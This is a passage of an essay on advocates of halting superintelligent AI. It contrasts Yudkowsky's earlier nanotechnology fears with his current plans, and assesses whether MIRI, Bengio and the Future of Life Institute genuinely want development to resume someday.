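Fear was already part of Yudkowsky's plan in 2000, when he wanted AI to save humanity from nanotechnology. He now fears AI and wants smarter people to save humanity from it. He and Soares write in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* that enhanced humans could never compete with a superintelligence, but might help find a solution.

| | 2000 | Since 2023 |
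|---|---|---|
| Technology he most fears | Nanotechnology | Superintelligent AI |
| Technology that might save humanity | Superintelligent AI | Human intelligence enhancement |
| What to do about the feared technology | Build AI before it arrives | Stop it worldwide |

The comparison fails in the bottom row. In 2000 Yudkowsky didn't ask governments to stop nanotechnology, because he thought suppressing a technology did more harm than good. Today he and Soares make an exception for AI because it endangers everyone, but that reason would have applied equally to the nanoweapons he expected.

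Yudkowsky's failed forecast about nanotechnology is a good reason to be wary of his forecasts about AI. But Hinton and Bengio came to fear AI without having shared his fear of nanotechnology. Yudkowsky also wanted the benefits of the technology that had frightened him most. In the 2007 essay, he mentions medical nanotechnology as a way to keep very old people alive and healthy.

The new rescue plan also needs time, whereas the remedy Yudkowsky chose in 2000 required him to hurry. A reader of *New cause area human intelligence amplification*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observed that an enhanced child born today would not be an active researcher for at least 20 to 25 years, while AGI might arrive within 15. The plan therefore needs a long halt, or at least a great deal of luck.

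tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, offers a short argument that human intelligence amplification (HIA) would make humanity safer. Making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the risk of extinction, and our present level is unlikely to be exactly the best one, so more intelligence would probably help. The first step is doubtful, because a less intelligent humanity might take centuries longer to build a superintelligence. A worldwide halt would make this objection weaker, since smarter people would not be free to use their abilities to build one sooner.

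### A test of sincerity

Anyone can say they still want a wonderful future, so a more practical test is whether an advocate states conditions for resuming, works towards them, and supports other powerful technologies in the meantime. An advocate could fail this test and still be right about the danger. The table shows how the test applies to MIRI, Bengio and the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for both a pause and a ban.

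| | States conditions for resuming | Works towards them | Supports other powerful technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Yes, but names no decisive result | Partly; its research comes after policy and communication | Yes, including nuclear energy, human enhancement and narrow AI |
| Yoshua Bengio | Yes, by signing the 2025 statement on superintelligence | Yes, through LawZero | Yes, at least AI that helps scientists |
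| Future of Life Institute | Yes: scientific consensus and strong public support | Mostly indirectly, by campaigning for time and for safety research | Yes, at least other kinds of AI |

MIRI's weakest result is on work towards resuming development after a halt. In an interview with the Carnegie Endowment, Soares described MIRI as an institute that has long tried to make smarter-than-human AI "go well". MIRI now puts most of its effort into preventing anyone from building such AI. This is consistent with its belief that present-day humans can't solve alignment in time, but it leaves most of the work of ending a halt to other people. For example, MIRI recommends enhancing human intelligence, but this isn't one of its own three main activities.

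Bengio meets the work test best, because he is trying to build a safer kind of AI himself. But he never set out to build Yudkowsky's future. His work shows that he wants safe and useful AI, and he could want that without any interest in million-year lives or distant galaxies.

The Future of Life Institute's campaign teaches the public to fear superintelligence, but its statement would keep the ban in place until the public strongly supports building it. DebateUS notes that opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops has lasted for decades despite scientific consensus that they are safe. If the campaign is effective enough, the public may still oppose superintelligence after scientists agree it can be built safely, and the institute would then have to campaign for the technology if it wanted the ban lifted.

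An advocate can make it clearer that a delay is meant to be temporary by proposing an end date. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios, recommends in *AI 2040: Plan A* that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. This leaves less doubt that the group wants humanity to build it eventually. But if alignment turned out to need another ten years, governments would have to choose between keeping to the date and waiting until superintelligence was safe to build.
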